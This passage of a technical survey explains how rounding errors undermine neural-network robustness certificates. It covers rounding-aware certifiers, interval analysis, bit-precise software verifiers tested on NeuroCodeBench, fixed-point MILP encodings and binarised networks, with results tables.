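- **Overflow.** The largest finite binary16 number is 65,504. If a partial sum goes far enough past that, it becomes infinite, even if later terms would have brought it back down.
- **Underflow.** Near zero, floating-point numbers are evenly spaced, so a product can lose all its digits. The remedy is to add a small absolute error, 2⁻¹⁵⁰ per product in binary32. Some software replaces such tiny results with zero, which requires a larger constant.
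- **Other algorithms.** Winograd convolution doesn't add up the products wᵢxᵢ. In the earlier example with pixels 10⁻⁸, 0 and 1 and filter weights 1, 0 and 0, the formula allows an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but Winograd's method is off by 10⁻⁸, the entire result.

### A certifier that allows for rounding

Murray turned this kind of analysis into a working certifier. Murray had also co-written the exact-arithmetic certifier that issued the false certificates described earlier. The exact-arithmetic certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

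Murray searched the three untampered networks for failures and found 30 per network in each of binary16, binary32 and binary64, checking every failure in exact arithmetic. The binary64 failures occurred at radii between about 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even double precision doesn't make the certificates strictly true.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. With any constant L, the change in the margin must shrink to nothing as two inputs approach each other. In a floating-point program, two neighbouring inputs can round differently and give margins a fixed amount apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-valued network and accounts for rounding separately. For any x′ within ε of x,

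deployed margin at x′

 ≥ real margin at x′ − E′

 ≥ real margin at x − Lε − E′

 ≥ deployed margin at x − E − Lε − E′.

E bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E′ bounds it at every point in the region. If the last line is positive, the deployed network gives x′ the same label as x. For example, if the program computes a margin of 0.5 at x and Lε is 0.42, the certificate holds as long as E + E′ is less than 0.08.

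The error formula is valid only if nothing overflows, so the certifier checks for overflow one layer at a time. It uses the error limit for each layer to bound the inputs to the next.

Murray's worst-case limits are often much larger than the real errors. A developer who has time before deployment can tighten them by also running the network on x in binary64 and measuring how far the binary32 values are from the binary64 ones. The binary64 run has rounding errors too, but their proven limit is tiny, so the certifier can add it to the measured difference to get a valid limit. The sizes of the hidden values measured in the same run also help tighten the limit for the rest of the region.

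The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each binary32 network classified correctly and the certifier proved robust. (HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements.)

| Test set | Assuming real arithmetic | Worst-case limits | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
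| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

In binary64, every certificate on these networks still held after allowing for rounding. In binary16, the certifier proves nothing, and it does not run at all on CIFAR10 because the images have 3,072 values, which makes nu (the number of values times the unit roundoff) 1.5.

The loss on CIFAR10 is large because the input is large relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, whereas the allowance for perturbations grows with ε. The input's size is about 207 times ε on CIFAR10 and only 35 times ε on EMNIST. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. Width has a smaller effect: on HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss in certified inputs from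 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, and measurements recovered about four fifths of it.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It certified nothing on the tampered networks at the usual radii, which is the safe result given their inflated rounding errors.

Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The Rocq proof assumes a fixed order of addition, and extending it to other orders relies on a standard textbook result. The method covers fully connected ReLU networks, but not activations such as tanh, which introduce their own rounding errors, or specialised hardware routines that depart from the standard floating-point model.

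A MILP can also describe rounded arithmetic. Murray cites *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose program, FMIPVerify, represents floating-point values by intervals of real numbers. Its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. So far, only the method that summarises all the rounding in a single number scales, and it fails to prove some properties that are true.

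### Intervals that round the way the program does

Outward rounding makes an interval contain the exact result. To bound only what the program computes, a verifier can instead round both ends to nearest, as the program does. *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines interval analysis this way. For 2⁵³ + 1 in binary64, outward rounding gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, but rounding to nearest gives the single point 2⁵³, which is the program's result but not the exact sum. The method is sound for the deployed network as long as the program adds its terms in the order the analysis assumes, which is left to right in the paper's definition.

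Interval bounds are usually too wide to be useful, but Hwang and colleagues prove that they can be exact for a suitably chosen network. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network computes the correctly rounded function, and interval analysis of that network gives the exact smallest and largest output over every box of inputs. So if a perfectly robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust using only interval analysis.

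The result doesn't make existing networks easier to verify. According to Hwang and colleagues, the best provably robust networks classify less than 63% of CIFAR10 images correctly, compared with over 99% for ordinary ones. Their theorem rules out one explanation for this gap, that provably robust networks can't express accurate classifiers. Finding networks that are both accurate and provably robust by training remains a problem.

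### Modelling every bit

Error bounds limit the size of a rounding error but leave its exact value unknown. Software verifiers, which engineers normally use to find bugs in C programs, can instead calculate exactly how each operation rounds.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), to show why floating-point details can matter. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In binary32, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The drop comes from rounding the sum 1 + x. Binary32 numbers are twice as far apart above 16 as they are just below it, so the sum for the larger x falls between two of them, and the program rounds it up. The denominator then grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the quotient falls. A verifier that assumed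 SoftSign never decreases could compute a range that excludes an output the program produces.

To use a software verifier, an engineer first converts the network to C. The program declares inputs with arbitrary values, restricts them to the allowed region, runs the network, and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier then checks whether any input can lead to that call. The C code also fixes the order of additions, although a compiler allowed to rearrange arithmetic could still change it.

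A bounded model checker, a common type of software verifier, unrolls the program's loops and translates each operation into a logical formula. A binary32 variable becomes 32 true-or-false variables. The formula for adding two numbers encodes the steps of comparing their exponents, shifting the significand of the number with the smaller exponent into line, adding bit by bit with carries, shifting the result back into standard form, and rounding. A satisfiability solver then looks for input bits that make the whole formula true and lead to the error call. The solver needs no tolerance, because every variable is either true or false.

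The formulas are enormous, however. Multiplying two 24-bit significands by long multiplication takes 576 single-bit products. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so its multiplications alone require about 7.5 million such products, though the tool can simplify many of them because the weights are known. A MILP for the same network ignores rounding, so it needs only 300 integer variables, one for each ReLU.

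### What NeuroCodeBench found

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property that is known to hold (450 programs) or fail (462 programs). For programs with a single input, the developers could establish the answer by trying every binary32 number. Other programs, such as networks that encode logic formulas, have a known answer by construction.

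Some of the networks come from VNN-COMP, where verifiers had already found counterexamples. Manino and colleagues reran those counterexamples in the C version and dropped two of the 208 queries because none of their known counterexamples still violated the property. Counts of how often a change of program invalidates ordinary competition results are rare. This one covers only violations, and the researchers had to trust the original verifiers for competition queries with no known counterexample.

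Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per query:

| Tool | Correct | False counterexamples | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

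Tools designed to model every bit still get many answers wrong, largely because of functions such as the exponential and tanh. A C program calls these functions from a standard library, and the verifier often has no code for them. If it allows the missing function to return impossible values, it can find violations that never occur. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs disappeared, with little change in the number of correct ones. CBMC also gave 24 wrong answers on the networks that encode logic formulas, but these must have another cause because those networks use only ReLUs. All ten of PeSCo's false proofs were on the same kind of network.

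CBMC may be more useful than its error rate suggests. It correctly reported 305 of the 462 violations, and all of its errors were false counterexamples, which rerunning the compiled program would expose. It was less impressive at proofs, confirming only 66 of the 450 true properties. ESBMC confirmed 76 and made no mistakes. However, Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, caution that some verdicts from any of the tools could be correct by luck.

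None of the tools scaled well. The average tool solved 42% of the queries on single layers with two to ten inputs, but less than 10% on complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 queries on a family of networks whose hidden layers had 4 to 24 neurons, and ten of those were on the narrowest networks. For wider layers, it found a few violations but completed no proofs. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning queries from VNN-COMP, and the other seven tools solved none.

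Testing can improve the tools. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on the collection, largely because of a bug in a proof method unrelated to neural networks. An earlier edition of NeuroCodeBench exposed the bug, and the 2024 version of ESBMC made no errors. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers, but only 114 correct ones.

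Bit-precise verification can check an activation function or a small layer, where an unexpected rounding effect like SoftSign's would originate. It can't yet prove much about a complete network with even a few dozen neurons per layer.

### Whole-number networks

Many small devices run networks in integer arithmetic because it is faster and uses less power. Integer addition also gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits its format. If weights and inputs are 8-bit integers between −128 and 127, no product is larger than 16,384, and 784 of them add up to at most about 12.8 million. That fits in a 32-bit total, which can hold more than two billion.

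A narrower total can make the result depend on the order of addition again, because some hardware saturates, replacing a number that is too large with the largest one it can store. If an 8-bit total saturates at 127, working from left to right gives 27 for 100 + 100 − 100 but 100 for 100 − 100 + 100. Saturating only once, after the whole sum, avoids this.

Such networks usually represent fractions in fixed point. The program stores a whole number N that stands for N/2ᶠ, where F is the number of fractional bits. With two fractional bits, 6.125 becomes 24.5, which the program rounds down and stores as 24, representing 6. The product of two such numbers has 2F fractional bits, so the program adds up the products and then drops the last F bits, which rounds the result down.

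A proof about the original network doesn't cover its fixed-point version. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example whose output is never below 2.09375 in ordinary arithmetic. With four fractional bits, the output can be 2.0625, because one input has a lower limit of 2.09375, or 33.5/16, which the fixed-point program stores as 33/16.

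Their method describes the fixed-point program exactly in a MILP. Sums and products with fixed weights are already linear, so the main difficulty is rounding down. Suppose the program divides a whole number t by 2ᶠ and rounds down to z. Mistry and colleagues require z to be a whole number and add the constraints

t/2ᶠ − c ≤ z ≤ t/2ᶠ,

where c is a constant that is at least 1 − 2⁻ᶠ and less than 1. For t = 55 and F = 2, t/2ᶠ is 13.75. With c = 0.75, z has to lie between 13 and 13.75, so it must be 13. The same constraints work if the division comes out even. For t = 52 they require z to lie between 12.25 and 13, which again leaves only 13. Saturation and the ReLU are a minimum and a maximum, which MILP solvers can handle with 0–1 variables.

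The constraints are exact, but Mistry and colleagues solve them with Gurobi, which computes in floating point with tolerances. They recommend c = 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ for B-bit words. With 8-bit words and an exact quotient of 13, the wrong answer z = 12 violates the lower constraint by 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit words the violation would be only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than Gurobi's strictest tolerance, so the solver could accept 12. A smaller c would make the violation larger. An error of this kind adds false counterexamples, which can be identified conclusively by running the fixed-point program on them, because it gives the same result every time. But Gurobi could still wrongly discard a branch, as on any other MILP, and return a false proof.

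A bit-exact method must also model every detail of the program correctly. The paper's general formula gives the correct range for a signed 8-bit number, −128 to 127, but the worked examples saturate at −256 and 255. A verifier with the same mistake could let a neuron reach 200 when the deployed program stops at 127, so its proof would be about a different program.

Earlier verifiers for fixed-point networks translated them into formulas about bits. Mistry and colleagues report that their method solved significantly more queries on most benchmarks than these verifiers did, and took about a tenth of the time where both succeeded. The choice of solver also made a large difference. On 500 queries about a small collision-avoidance network, Gurobi spent a total of 46 seconds solving, while GLPK timed out on 191 queries.

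Their largest networks classify digits with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which makes them larger than almost any network the software verifiers could handle. The MILP has 278,485 variables, nearly one for each weight, because the encoding gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. When all values have the same format, these copies are exact and presolve can remove them. The rounding is harder to simplify. When the solver drops the integer constraints to compute a bound, z can be almost one unit too low at every neuron, so the solver may have to branch to recover values that the program would calculate directly.

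### Binarised networks

A binarised network goes further and restricts weights to two values, usually −1 and +1. If the neurons' outputs have the same two values, each product is +1 when the weight and the input agree and −1 when they differ. A neuron with five inputs and k agreements computes 2k − 5, which is positive exactly when k is at least 3. The sign of the result therefore depends only on the number of agreements, and a logical formula can express "at least 3 of these 5" without arithmetic on fractions.

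Satisfiability solvers are well suited to binarised networks because they work on true-or-false variables without tolerances, so neither the verifier nor the deployed network has rounding error to account for. Jia and Rinard, who warned that users of fast inference software have few ways to get sound results, also worked on exact verification of these networks. Mistry and colleagues mention an extension of Marabou to networks with both binary and ordinary weights, but the ordinary layers reintroduce floating-point rounding.

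The drawback is that the developer has to deploy a different network. For fixed-point networks this drawback may be small or absent. Mistry and colleagues cite earlier work that found little loss of accuracy, and they describe conversion to fixed point as standard practice on embedded devices, so many developers would do it anyway. Two-valued weights are a much more severe restriction and usually reduce accuracy more on difficult tasks. In either case the developer has to measure accuracy again on the converted network, and any layer that still runs in floating point needs an error limit like Murray's.
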